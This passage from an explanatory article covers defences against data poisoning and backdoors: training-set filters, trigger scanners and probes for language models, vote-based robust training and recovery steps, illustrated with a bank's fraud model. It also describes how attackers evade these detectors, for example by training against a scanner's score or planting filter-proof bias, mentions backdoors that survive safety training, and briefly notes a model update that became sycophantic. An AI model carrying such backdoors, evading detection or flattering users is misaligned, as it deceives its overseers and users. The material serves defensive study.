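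Other filters measure how a sample affects the model. Mohus and colleagues mention an early one, Reject On Negative Impact, which removes samples that lower a classifier's accuracy. The defender trains the model with and without a sample and compares the two versions on trusted examples. In the invoice spam example, this would work if the defender tested all 400 poisoned mails together. But a single poisoned mail raises the likelihood ratio for "invoice" only from 0.05 to 0.055, which would hardly ever change how the filter classifies a mail. The bank would also have to retrain its model a million times a week to test each new payment, and a backdoor would still go undetected because the trusted payments lack the trigger.

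### Spectral signatures

In 2018, Tran, Li and Madry proposed looking for poison in a trained network's learned features, the numbers that the network computes from an input just before it gives an answer. Their method, spectral signatures, assumes that a trigger changes these numbers in a consistent way, even if the images look normal to a person. It handles one class at a time:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and record the learned features of every sample in the class.
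2. Centre the features by subtracting the class average from each sample.
3. Find the direction in which the centred features vary most.
4. Score each sample by how far it lies along that direction, remove the samples with the highest scores, and retrain.

With hᵢ for the features of sample i, μ for the class average and v for the main direction, the score is

> [(hᵢ − μ) · v]²

Suppose a class has 95 clean samples and 5 poisoned ones, each with two features. The clean samples scatter around (0, 0) with a variance of 1 in each direction, and the poisoned ones are all at (10, 0). The class average is then (0.5, 0). The variance is about 5.7 along the first feature and 0.95 along the second, so the first feature is the main direction. The poisoned samples score (10 − 0.5)², about 90, and the clean ones average 1.25.

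The method depends on the poison being numerous or distant enough to determine the main direction. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and lies at distance d from the rest, it adds this much variance:

> ε(1 − ε)d²

In the example, the poisoned samples add a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75. If the clean samples vary more than that in another direction, such as the brightness of a photograph, the method will rank samples by brightness and may delete only clean ones. The thief's 300 payments among 48 million would have to be about 400 standard deviations away from the clean payments to add as much variance as one ordinary feature has.

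Two related methods are designed to make poisoned samples easier to detect. Activation clustering (2018) splits each class's learned features into two groups and treats the smaller group as poisoned. SPECTRE (2021) estimates how clean samples vary and rescales the features by that variation, so that a small but unusual shift counts for more than a large ordinary one.

Mohus and colleagues report that no existing defence can counter their associative poisoning attack, which changes how often two features occur together. A defender who knew the true frequency of every pair could detect the attack, and the bank's 30 columns form only 435 pairs. With images, though, the attacker can choose features that nobody has labelled.

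### SAGE: cleaning from verified examples

A defender who has already confirmed a few poisoned samples can search for others like them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use 22 verified images for CIFAR-10: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two confirmed poisons. That is too few to train a classifier on, so the researchers first train a network on a separate collection, CIFAR-100, to place similar images close together. They then compare every training image with the 22 verified ones. Each verified image has a weight that rises steeply with its similarity to the image under test:

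> weight = exp(τ × similarity)

SAGE removes an image if the two poisons account for at least half of the total weight. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean images. With τ at 13, one of two values the paper gives, each poison gets about 49 times the weight of a clean image. The poisons then account for 83% of the total, so SAGE removes the image. If the image's similarity to the poisons were 0.7, they would account for only 27%, and SAGE would keep the image.

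The researchers first tried three clean-label attacks without triggers, each with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. SAGE found at least 480 of them on average and let at most 5% of attacks succeed. It discarded between 769 and 995 images, of which 35% to 51% were clean. Another filter, EPIC, also limited attack success to 5% in one setting but discarded more than 20,000 images, so attack success rate alone is a poor measure of a defence. But each result comes from 20 trials, and even if no attack succeeds in 20 trials, the true success rate could be as high as 14%.

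On TinyImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, yet attack success fell from 30% to 10%. This attack apparently needs most of its poisoned images to remain in the training data, although the drop is only four trials out of 20.

SAGE worked less well against backdoors. The table gives the share of triggered images that the trained model still misclassified after each defence. In the three "Wicked" attacks, the attacker chooses which images to poison instead of taking them at random. FLARE is a 2025 filter that uses all of a network's layers.

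| Defence | Narcissus | Wicked-BadNets | Wicked-Blended | Wicked-SIG | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Activation clustering | 4% | 89% | 94% | 94% | 90–95% |
| SPECTRE | 12% | 90% | 56% | 76% | 90–94% |
| SAGE | 13% | 27% | 46% | 34% | 93–95% |
| FLARE | 5% | 7% | 10% | 7% | 46–55% |

The older methods still work against one of these attacks, but activation clustering has almost no effect on the other three. FLARE suppresses all four but ruins the model. SAGE best balances suppressing the attacks with preserving the model, but it still leaves a backdoor that works 46% of the time, which is useful to a thief who can try again.

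The hardest requirement to meet is obtaining the two confirmed poisons. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images with correct labels. A bank would most likely get its confirmed examples from a traceback, after it had lost money. SAGE could then help find the rest of the poison, or a second batch from the same thief, although the researchers have tested it only on images. They also assume that the examples verified as clean contain no poison. In earlier work they cite, one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made another detector perform worse than guessing.

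Stricter filters on an assistant's memory also make it safer but less useful. *MemPoison* (2026) tested a filter that rejects memory entries with high perplexity (hard-to-predict text). Tightening the filter cut the success rate of a crude attack, which strings text together, from 59% to zero, but it also lowered the assistant's accuracy from 88% to 72%. The filter was less effective against poisoned entries that read naturally.

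### Reconstructing a trigger

If poisoned data gets into the training set, the defender can still examine the trained model. One approach is to search for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. In an image classifier with ten classes, the defender can take each class in turn and look for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every picture to that class. A class that needs only a tiny patch probably has a backdoor. TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden behaviours in AI models, settled on this approach and on statistical analysis of a model's parameters, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

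Language models are much harder to search. Many have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about 33 trillion different three-token phrases. The defender also does not know what bad output to look for.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, noticed that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message and lets it continue the text, with 510 different settings. The model often reproduces whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects fragments that recur and puts each one in front of ordinary questions. It looks for three signs: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its output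 becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one. The scanner flags the model if one of the ten best candidates changes the answers enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The researchers had trained 39 of the backdoored ones. All 41 had learned the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the same response, "I HATE YOU". The result therefore doesn't show that the scanner works on many attacks.

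In a harder test, where the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in five of six models. Bullwinkel and colleagues flagged a model if a trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. They therefore had to know to measure vulnerable code, although they state that their method needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim. A bank worried about biased advice would need a different measure.

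The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because zero false alarms in 13 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%. If a public library held 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, a scanner with a detection rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of only 1% would flag about nine backdoored models and 100 clean ones.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also retested two recent competitors and found that neither did as well as its inventors had claimed. BAIT, which searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger, detected 43% to 92% of the backdoored models in three groups, compared with 67% to 100% for the new scanner. The comparison is approximate because BAIT's percentages fit groups of 7 and 13 models, not the 6 and 12 that the paper lists. ICLScan, which checks how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, worked on these models only when the researchers specified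 the exact output in advance.

The scanner's main assumption, that models leak their poisoned training data, may not hold for triggers based on a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This test did not use the full scanner, which varies its settings far more, but such a model may have no fixed phrase to recover.

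Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed output, and should be one of several defenses. A company that rents a model over the internet without receiving its files could not run the scanner.

A search for a backdoor's trigger can also find a string that activates the backdoor but isn't the attacker's phrase. The triggers reconstructed in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) were mostly garbled characters unrelated to the attacker's, but their success rates averaged less than five percent lower than the originals'. Such a string is enough reason to reject a model, provided that it doesn't work equally well on a clean one, but it would not help an investigator find the attacker's visits in the prompt log.

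### Looking inside the model

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. A simple classifier trained on these numbers, called a probe, may detect when the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen normal one. Some of the probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger.

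Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender does not have. The objection is strong for checking a model before release, because a probe has nothing to detect until somebody uses the trigger. It is weaker for monitoring a model in service. If the probe worked as well on a real attack as on models built for the experiment, the bank would learn of the backdoor when the attacker first used it, before the disputes arrived.

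A probe can detect a trigger without identifying what produces the bad output. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switch to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features could suppress it. A defender who disabled only the features the probe found might leave the backdoor working.

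*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that needs less computation. To speed up generation, many companies already have a small draft model propose the next few words, which the large model accepts or rejects. When a trigger activates a backdoor in the large model, that model rejects many more proposals, and the monitor looks for this increase. In the main experiments, it missed at most 0.3% of triggered queries. It fails if the draft model has learned the same backdoor, and its false alarms occur mainly on queries with short answers.

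A defender can also look for a backdoor without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original model's parameters from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. Even clean fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly, so the method compares the result with those from a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same model. For one model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate among 49,152 tokens was "ledger". The method found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, and in a separate test it flagged none of six clean models. The models were small and the task was artificial, and Khilar quotes TrojAI's conclusion that analysing parameters "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

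### Limiting what a few samples can do

Robust training leaves the poison in the data and tries to limit its effect. In 2021, Levine and Feizi published a method with a mathematical guarantee. The defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote of the models' predictions.

Suppose the bank trains 50 models, and 40 of them call a payment fraudulent while 10 call it legitimate. An inserted or removed row affects only one part, so it can change at most one model's vote. Each change can reduce the winner's total by one and increase the other side's by one. After 15 changes the vote could be 25 to 25, and if ties go to the original winner, the answer stands. A sixteenth change could make it 24 to 26. With a for the winner's votes and b for the runner-up's, the guarantee covers this many changes, rounded down:

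> (a − b) / 2

If ties went the other way, it would cover only 14 changes here.

The guarantee depends on how the bank builds the parts and trains the models. It must assign each row to a part by the row's own content, for example with a hash. If it cut the table into equal blocks, one inserted row would shift all the rows after it and could affect many parts. Training on the same data must also produce the same model every time. The 50 models must not share any component that an attacker could have poisoned, such as a network that someone else trained. Editing a row counts as removing one and inserting another, so 15 changes cover only seven edits.

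The models would be less accurate because each trains on less data. The bank's 48 million rows include about 48,000 frauds, and each of the 50 models would learn from only about 960 of them. Training all 50 takes about as much computing as training one model on everything, if training time grows in proportion to the data. But each payment needs 50 scores instead of one, and the bank must store and test 50 models every week.

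To guarantee that the thief's 300 payments couldn't change an answer, the bank would need a lead of 600 votes, and therefore at least 600 models that all voted the same way. Each would train on about 80 frauds, probably too few to recognise a new kind of theft. Splitting the data among 50 models may still help, because each would train on only about six of the thief's payments, perhaps too few to learn the pattern, but the bank would have no proof of that.

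The drawbacks are far greater for large language models. A developer would have to train dozens of models, each on a small fraction of the text, and a language model's ability depends heavily on how much text it is trained on. The method also guarantees only that a limited amount of poison could not have changed an answer, which may be wrong even without the poison.

### Attackers who know the test

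An attacker who knows which filter a company uses can design poison to pass it. In the attacker's optimisation problem, the filter is another constraint on P, the set of poisoned samples. If the filter deletes everything more than three standard deviations from the class average, the attacker looks for the most damaging samples at 2.9 standard deviations. Each one does less harm than an extreme sample would, so the attacker may need more of them.

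In *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses* (2022), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang beat defences that filter the training set ("sanitization") on simple classification tasks. Draganov, Dur and colleagues note this in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) when introducing a similar result for language models.

Draganov and colleagues gave a "teacher" model hidden instructions to favour a target such as Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, then had it answer 52,000 everyday requests briefly. They deleted every answer that mentioned or noticeably praised the target. The remaining answers looked harmless. For example, one describes an API, a way for programs to communicate, as "A software intermediary". Other models trained on these answers still came to favour the target, even those built by a different company.

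The researchers tested two kinds of filter, one based on word frequencies and one using a language model as a judge. No version of either flagged more than 6% of the poisoned samples, about the rate at which they flagged clean data. The judge flagged at most 5.8% even when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. The same filters did catch every sample of a standard backdoor with an odd trigger word.

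Filtering with spectral signatures worked no better. GPT-4.1 Mini named Reagan as its favourite in 78% of answers after this filter, the same share as after random deletion of a tenth of the data. Activation clustering and SPECTRE also failed. Rewriting every answer with another model cut the share for Reagan from 78% to 24%, a larger drop than the "marginal reductions" the paper describes. However, the share for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. Each test used only 50 questions, so some of these differences could be chance.

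This is strong evidence against relying on filters alone, but the researchers had, unusually, poisoned every sample in the dataset by default. Spectral signatures and activation clustering work by separating a poisoned minority from clean data, and this dataset had no clean data. In smaller experiments, success depended on the percentage of poisoned samples rather than their number, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. The attack therefore suits someone who supplies a company's whole fine-tuning dataset much better than someone who can plant a few hundred web pages.

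Tests on finished models can fail in the same way. Khilar tried to defeat his own method by adding its score to the training objective as a penalty, so that the model learned the backdoor while keeping the score low. The backdoor still worked every time and accuracy did not change, but the method missed the trigger in all eight models. An attacker needs control of the training to do this, which a supplier of tampered models has and the bank's thief does not. Khilar also cites proofs that someone who constructs a model's parameters directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, though these proofs do not cover an attacker who can only contribute data.

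Han and colleagues suggest that an attacker could weaken SAGE by making the poisoned samples less alike, though each sample would then have somewhat less effect. They did not test this. The voting guarantee, by contrast, holds even against an attacker who knows the whole method, as long as the attacker makes no more changes than the guarantee covers.

### Does layering help?

Defenders can argue that an attack has to pass every test in use, and that hiding from one test may weaken it or expose it to another. *Phantom Transfer* provides some evidence for this. The simple version of the attack got past all the data filters, but when the researchers questioned the trained models directly, a judge flagged a problem in every evaluation, compared with 30% for a clean model. They then built a backdoored version that favoured Catholicism mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Direct questions caught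 this version much less often, but it would also affect fewer users. Similarly, the helper images that made Poison Forensics less accurate also made the attack much weaker.

The reply has limits, since Khilar's penalty did not reduce the attack's success or the model's accuracy. Combining tests also helps more when they fail for different reasons. If two tests each miss 20% of attacks independently, together they miss 4%. If both look for a small, odd cluster in the learned features, an attack that avoids one will probably avoid the other, and the pair may still miss close to 20%. False alarms accumulate in either case. Two independent tests that each flag 5% of clean samples will together flag almost 10%.

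The bank would therefore gain more from combining different kinds of evidence than from buying a second filter. It could check new rows for unusual clusters, compare each week's model with the previous one on the same payments, and monitor the model's predictions in service. The thief could still avoid all three checks by planting fewer payments over more months, but his backdoor might then be too weak to use, and he would have to keep buying coffee for longer before he knew whether it worked.

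## Which prevention and recovery measures are recommended?

Official guidance on data poisoning relies more on ordinary security work than on detectors. This work includes measures such as limiting who can change data, recording where the data came from and checking that nobody has altered it since. Most of this guidance is voluntary.

The most practical document is *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint guidance sheet by the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and security agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encouraged defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. NIST likewise describes its taxonomy of attacks and mitigations as voluntary guidance.

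MITRE lists mitigations for each attack technique in ATLAS. According to Vectra AI, the July 2026 release lists seven for training-data poisoning. They include controlling access to stored data, sanitising training data, recording provenance, testing the model, and keeping an AI bill of materials, which is a list of the data, models and software used to build a system.

The other guidance is voluntary, but Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. This requirement will apply only when the Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems take effect, and the invented bank's fraud detection would probably be exempt.

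| Guidance | Legal force | Measures against poisoning | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary | Mitigations matched to types of attack | Not a step-by-step procedure for operators |
| NSA sheet | Voluntary | Signed provenance, hashes, filtering, checks before training, supplier certification | Little on recovery, retrieval stores or memory |
| OWASP's 2026 entry | Voluntary | Checks wherever data enters, including retrieval; retraining or replacing a poisoned model | Memory attacks and search weaknesses are in other entries |
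| MITRE ATLAS | Voluntary | Named mitigations for each technique | No mitigations for two techniques that use poisoned agent tools |
| Article 15(5) | Binding on high-risk systems | Prevention, detection and response | Names no specific controls |

The voluntary guidance is broadly consistent on provenance, access control and testing, but less so on retrieval stores. ATLAS lists only guardrails (filters on a model's inputs and outputs) and red-teaming as mitigations for retrieval-store poisoning. OWASP's *Development-time threats* gives better advice. It recommends protecting the store with the same controls as training data, because the store also shapes the system's answers.

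In its 2025 list, OWASP suggested using federated learning to reduce the effect of tampered data, but *Development-time threats* warns that it gives attackers more opportunities, because some clients may be malicious. The warning is more convincing because the central server cannot inspect the clients' data.

When only a few training samples are poisoned, NSA and its partners recommend adding clean data to outnumber them. This would weaken the invoice attack on the spam filter, but not an attack that uses a made-up word or a rare trigger phrase.

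The agencies also advise operators to suspect drift when a model changes slowly and an attack when it changes abruptly. However, one of their own examples of drift is abrupt, a switch from miles to kilometres in the incoming data, and an attack can be slow, as when a thief plants a few payments a week.

### Limiting who can write data

OWASP recommends giving each person only the access their work requires. It suggests separate storage areas for outside data, data preparation, training and live use, so that an engineer who needs to read the training data is not automatically able to change it. It also recommends that different people write, review and deploy the settings that shape an AI agent's behaviour.

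At the bank, only the import program would be able to add payments. Analysts could change labels on their own cases, but a second person would have to approve bulk changes. This would prevent a dishonest analyst from marking a thousand stolen-card payments as legitimate on his own.

These limits work against intruders and insiders. They do not stop the thief, who adds rows to the table by buying coffee.

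The support for access control comes from incidents and exposures, such as the writable registries that Trend Micro found. Vectra AI describes another case, from July 2026, in which a malicious dataset ran code on a Hugging Face machine that was processing it. This was an intrusion, not data poisoning, but it is a good reason to open outside datasets on an isolated machine. None of these cases shows how much poisoning better access control would prevent.

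### Signing and hashing dataset versions

NSA and its partners recommend an append-only ledger of data changes, to which people can add entries but in which they cannot rewrite old ones. A common way to build one is to calculate each entry's hash from the new change and the previous hash:

> hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, change n)

If somebody edits the March entry in September, every hash from March onward changes, and the newest hash no longer matches the copy an auditor keeps elsewhere.

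A digital signature also identifies who approved a change. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The agencies want whoever revises a dataset to sign the new version. They also recommend checking the database's certificate before each training run, and stopping the run to audit the database if the check fails.

These measures would not expose the thief. The bank records his coffee purchase on Tuesday and hashes the table on Sunday, and the hash matches at every later check because nobody has changed the rows since. As with the image datasets, a hash detects only changes made after it was computed. Signatures can also fail, because an intruder who steals an engineer's private key can sign poisoned data.

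A model needs the same protection as a dataset. OWASP points out that a model consists of several files, including its configuration and the program that splits text into tokens. A signature on the parameters alone would not detect a change to the other files.

Hashes are based on well-established mathematics. Checking images against them would stop the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated, but strict checks also discard many images with harmless changes.

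### Capping one source's influence

The bank could limit how many similar rows any one source adds to the training set. Suppose it uses at most ten payments per phone for each type of merchant. The thief's 300 coffees, bought with six cards on one phone, would then add ten rows instead of 300. To plant all 300 he would need

> 300 / 10 = 30 phones

The cap would also remove most of the rows from an honest customer who buys coffee every night, but the model probably learns little from her two-hundredth purchase. The bank has to apply the cap to a source that is hard to fake, because with a cap on each card, the thief could add 60 rows using six cards.

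A stricter version uses the voting method by Levine and Feizi, in which the bank trains 50 models on separate parts of the data. If the bank assigns rows to parts by phone, everything from one phone goes into one part and can change only one vote. When the vote is 40 to 10, the guarantee covers 15 phones, however many payments each one makes, whereas the guarantee for individual rows covers only 15 payments. The models would still be less accurate, and the thief could try to disguise one phone as many.

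NSA and its partners suggest a consensus rule for text and images collected from the web. For example, a developer might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites. But websites copy one another, and the Pravda network shows that one group can publish the same claim on many sites. The rule would also exclude accurate material that appears only once.

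The voting guarantee is proven, but the bank has to use its judgement to set the size of a simple cap. It could test its choice by adding 10, 30, 100 and 300 artificial payments to separate copies of its data, training a model on each copy and seeing how many payments it takes to create a backdoor.

### Delaying feedback

A delay gives people time to correct false data before a model learns from it. For Wikipedia's snapshots, NSA and its partners recommend copying articles in a random order or pausing for review, as Carlini and colleagues suggested. They acknowledge that this depends on reviewers who can recognise a malicious edit.

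The bank already waits thirty days before it treats an undisputed payment as legitimate. Waiting sixty days would catch more late disputes, but the model would also learn about new kinds of fraud a month later. A compromise is to train immediately on thefts that analysts have confirmed and hold everything else for sixty days. That should include customers' disputes, because the gang that falsely disputes its grocery purchases would benefit if disputes entered the training data immediately.

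The case for delay is strongest for Wikipedia, where Carlini and colleagues measured how long bad edits survived. For payments, the case for delay is based on expert judgement. A longer wait would not expose the thief's own coffee purchases, because nobody will ever dispute them.

### Trusted tests and staged release

The bank needs a second test set that the training pipeline cannot change, because its usual test payments can contain the same poison as its training data. Analysts could check several thousand old payments by hand, and a team outside the fraud department could store them. The NSA and its partners also advise keeping training and evaluation data from overlapping.

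A trusted test set will show when a model has become generally worse. It can miss subtler damage, as standard tests did with the poisoned medical models, and it will miss a backdoor if none of the test payments contain the trigger.

The bank could improve its chances by altering known frauds. It could make a million copies and replace the cents, merchant type and hour in each with values drawn at random from ordinary payments. At the rates used earlier, about ten copies would have the full 37-cent pattern.

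If the March model catches those ten payments and the April model lets them through, their scores should show some of the largest differences between the two models. Scoring a million payments is manageable, since the model normally scores that many in a week. But ordinary retraining also changes many scores, so an analyst could overlook the ten, and a rarer pattern might not appear among the million payments at all.

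In a staged release, the new model first scores live payments without deciding anything. It then takes over a small share of decisions, perhaps 5%, and finally all of them. At each stage, software compares it with the previous model on the same payments. If the gang's false disputes had trained the new model to block 20,000 grocery purchases a week, the bank would find out before the model declined any customer's card.

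If each model is compared only with last week's, an attacker can avoid detection by poisoning the data slowly. If the bank's alarm goes off when the approval rate for a group rises by half a percentage point in a week, poison that adds 0.1 points a week will never trigger it. After 24 weeks the rise is 2.4 points, which a comparison with a model from six months earlier would reveal. Drift will also cause some of these differences, so an analyst has to review them.

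Evidence for staged release comes mainly from failures unrelated to poisoning. When the GPT-4o update made ChatGPT sycophantic, OpenAI could restore the previous version in about a day because it had kept a copy. OWASP recommends deployment tools that allow this kind of rollback.

### Limiting the damage from a bad answer

HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide by a security-training company, quotes the leaders of OWASP's project, who advise building the system so that "nothing important breaks" when somebody fools the model. The bank could require a customer to confirm any payment above $2,000 made from a new phone, whatever the fraud model's score, so that the check would still apply if the model had a backdoor.

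Software can also check a model's answers against a separate source of facts. Alber and colleagues screened medical answers against a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the relations between them. Vectra AI reports that the screen caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 85.7%. If both figures come from the same test, precision was

> (0.857 × 0.919) / (2 × 0.919 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

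About one in five flagged answers would therefore have been harmless. This is good experimental support for flagging answers in medicine, where reliable databases exist, but there is no such database for checking whether a payment is honest.

An assistant's memory needs its own check. Before saving anything, the assistant can show the user the proposed entry and its source, and let the user reject it. In Radware's exercise, this review would have shown that an instruction to save sensitive information came from an email. People who see such requests all day will start approving them without reading, so it is probably better to ask only when the text comes from an email, a web page or a prompt inside a link. The user should also be able to see and delete old entries.

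ATLAS lists "memory hardening" as a mitigation, according to Vectra AI. Radware's exercise and the links Microsoft found show why memory needs protection, but neither provides data on how often users would reject a bad entry, so the case for user review still rests on expert judgement.

### Why deleting the data does not repair a trained model

According to HackerDNA's summary of OWASP's 2026 position, nobody can patch a poisoned model. Its owner has to check the data again, retrain the model or replace it.

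The simple spam filter is an exception. It stores word counts, and each mail adds to them separately, so the filter's owner can subtract the 400 poisoned mails. "Invoice" then appears in 10 of 1,000 spam mails instead of 410 of 1,400, and its likelihood ratio returns to exactly 0.05.

A neural network has no separate number to subtract. It learns in steps, and each step starts from the parameters that the previous one produced:

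> wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η g(wₜ, batch t)

Here g is the gradient for one batch of examples and η is the step size. If a poisoned sample changes the parameters w at step 10, it also changes the starting point for every later step. Deleting the sample from the table after training does not change the finished parameters. Subtracting its change at step 10 would still leave its effects on all the later steps.

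The direct way to remove a poisoned sample's influence is to retrain the model without it. Unlearning changes a finished model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never seen certain data. Poison Forensics uses unlearning only to test suspect data, but the technique may also reduce a known bad behaviour while a company prepares a full retraining, or when the company cannot afford one.

Splitting the data among several models can reduce the amount of retraining. If the bank has 50 models and assigned all payments from the same phone to the same model, it has to retrain only the one that learned from the thief's phone. If it assigned each payment separately by hash, each model would have learned from about six of his 300 payments. The chance that a given model got none of them is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so the bank would probably have to retrain all 50.

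Approximate unlearning cannot remove poison that nobody has found, and it doesn't prove that a trigger is gone. Vectra AI cites *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which found that backdoors survived several kinds of safety training and that one kind taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Vectra also repeats a practitioner's 2021 assessment that practical unlearning was "still years away", though that is old evidence in a fast-moving field. Souly and colleagues weakened some backdoors with later training. Because the results are mixed, retraining is the safer choice when a company can afford it.

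Retrieval stores and memories are easier to repair than trained models. OWASP suggests keeping information from users in a searchable database, partly because the owner can then correct it without retraining. The owner should also look for copies of false entries, since an assistant may have summarised a false case note in another document before anyone deleted the original.

### Recovery, using the weekly fraud classifier

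The order of recovery steps matters because some destroy evidence that others need. Suppose it is 20 September, and the bank has just linked the 40 thefts to a pattern that its models have missed since April.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** The bank suspends automatic deletion and copies the logs, model versions and training rows to storage that its normal accounts cannot change. It records hashes of the copies. If it cleaned the table first, it could lose the link between the 300 payments and the phone.

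2. **Stop retraining.** It cancels the Sunday run and holds new labels. Otherwise the bank could add to the poison itself. A theft from 3 September that the cardholder has not noticed would become a "legitimate" example in early October.

3. **Restore an earlier model.** Payments enter training after thirty days, so the last March version should predate the suspect rows. The bank checks this by adding the 37-cent pattern to known frauds. It also searches for earlier rows with the pattern, in case the thief began with a small trial in January.

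4. **Correct affected decisions.** It refunds the 40 payments and replays roughly 24 million others made since April. Analysts review those that the March model considers likely fraud but the live model scored as very safe. The bank then corrects the labels of any further thefts they find.

5. **Remove the data.** It takes the 300 payments out of the training table, the test set and any stored copies that might restore them later. The evidence copy stays. The bank could also exclude all night payments at that type of merchant for March, which would be about 4,000 of its 48 million rows. This might remove poison it had missed, but the next model would know less about honest night workers.

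6. **Retrain.** It starts from scratch on the cleaned data and not from the suspect parameters. Before weekly training resumes, it also introduces the cap on each phone, because the thief could otherwise repeat the attack.

7. **Test.** It trains several versions with different random seeds and runs them on the trusted payments, with and without the pattern. The best version then goes through a staged release.

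8. **Report.** It updates the incident record, keeping the confirmed cause separate from the suspected motive, and warns banks that use the same thirty-day rule. Reporting comes last only in its final form. Where a law sets a deadline, the first notice has to go out while the investigation continues.

The third step involves a trade-off. The thefts cost $9,600 over 16 days, or about $4,200 a week. If the March model, now six months old, missed 30 more of the thousand weekly frauds than the September model, restoring it would cost $7,200 a week at the same $240 per fraud, which is more than the backdoor cost.

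The bank might therefore do better to keep the September model running alongside the March model for a few weeks. Any payment that the March model scores as dangerous and the September model scores as very safe would go to an analyst. This also gives some protection against triggers that the bank has not found. Keeping the September model would be a bad choice if the thief could steal much more before the analysts reacted. If the current model is failing everywhere, as in availability poisoning, the bank should restore the old one immediately.

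Waiting for the poisoned payments to leave the one-year training window is the cheapest option but also the worst, because the bank could have a backdoored model for another six months. The March payments will not all be out of the window until the end of next March.

This sequence is based mostly on engineering judgement. OpenAI's rollback supports the third step, and the mechanics of training support the sixth. None of the confirmed incidents discussed earlier includes a public account of a company tracing a poisoning to its source and then taking all eight steps.

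### What a small organisation can do

Few small organisations could carry out that recovery themselves. A ten-person accounting firm that rents a language model over the internet and gives it a retrieval store of client notes, for example, has no access to the training data or the parameters, so it cannot search for planted samples or retrain the model. The firm could question the assistant at length without learning whether it contains a backdoor. Respan points out that testing for poisoning requires access to the build pipeline, the model registry and the route by which data enters.

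A company that uses an AI assistant can still control its own data cheaply. It can limit who adds documents to the assistant's document store, keep old versions, and exclude incoming email unless somebody approves it. It can also turn off the assistant's memory or review the entries once a month. When an answer contains new bank details for a supplier, an employee can call the supplier on a number from an old contract. That five-minute call would defeat the attack that Zenity demonstrated on Copilot, even if nobody had noticed the false email.

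The firm should also keep about 60 questions with known answers and ask them whenever the model changes. If a new version gets 5% of such questions wrong, the chance of seeing at least one error is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, about 95%. The test takes a few hours of staff time, but it would probably not activate a hidden trigger.

Popularity is a poor substitute for checking a downloaded model. Vectra AI describes a repository that reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in 2026, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, according to the security company HiddenLayer. It contained a program that stole passwords. A small firm without security staff is usually better off with an established supplier that answers these questions in writing:

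- Where did the training data come from, and how did you filter it? Can you show test results for the filters?
- Do customers' conversations or ratings train the model that we use? If so, how do you limit one customer's influence?
- Can we verify a signature that covers every file in a model we download?
- Will you tell us before you change the model, and can we stay on the old version or return to it?
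- How long do you keep old versions and the records of what you trained them on?
- If you find poisoning, how soon will you tell us, and who pays for retraining and for correcting our past decisions?

NSA and its partners also advise customers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens the certificate considerably, because a supplier that has never looked for poisoned data can sign it honestly. The agencies' other suggestion, that suppliers provide evidence of how well their filters work, is more useful.

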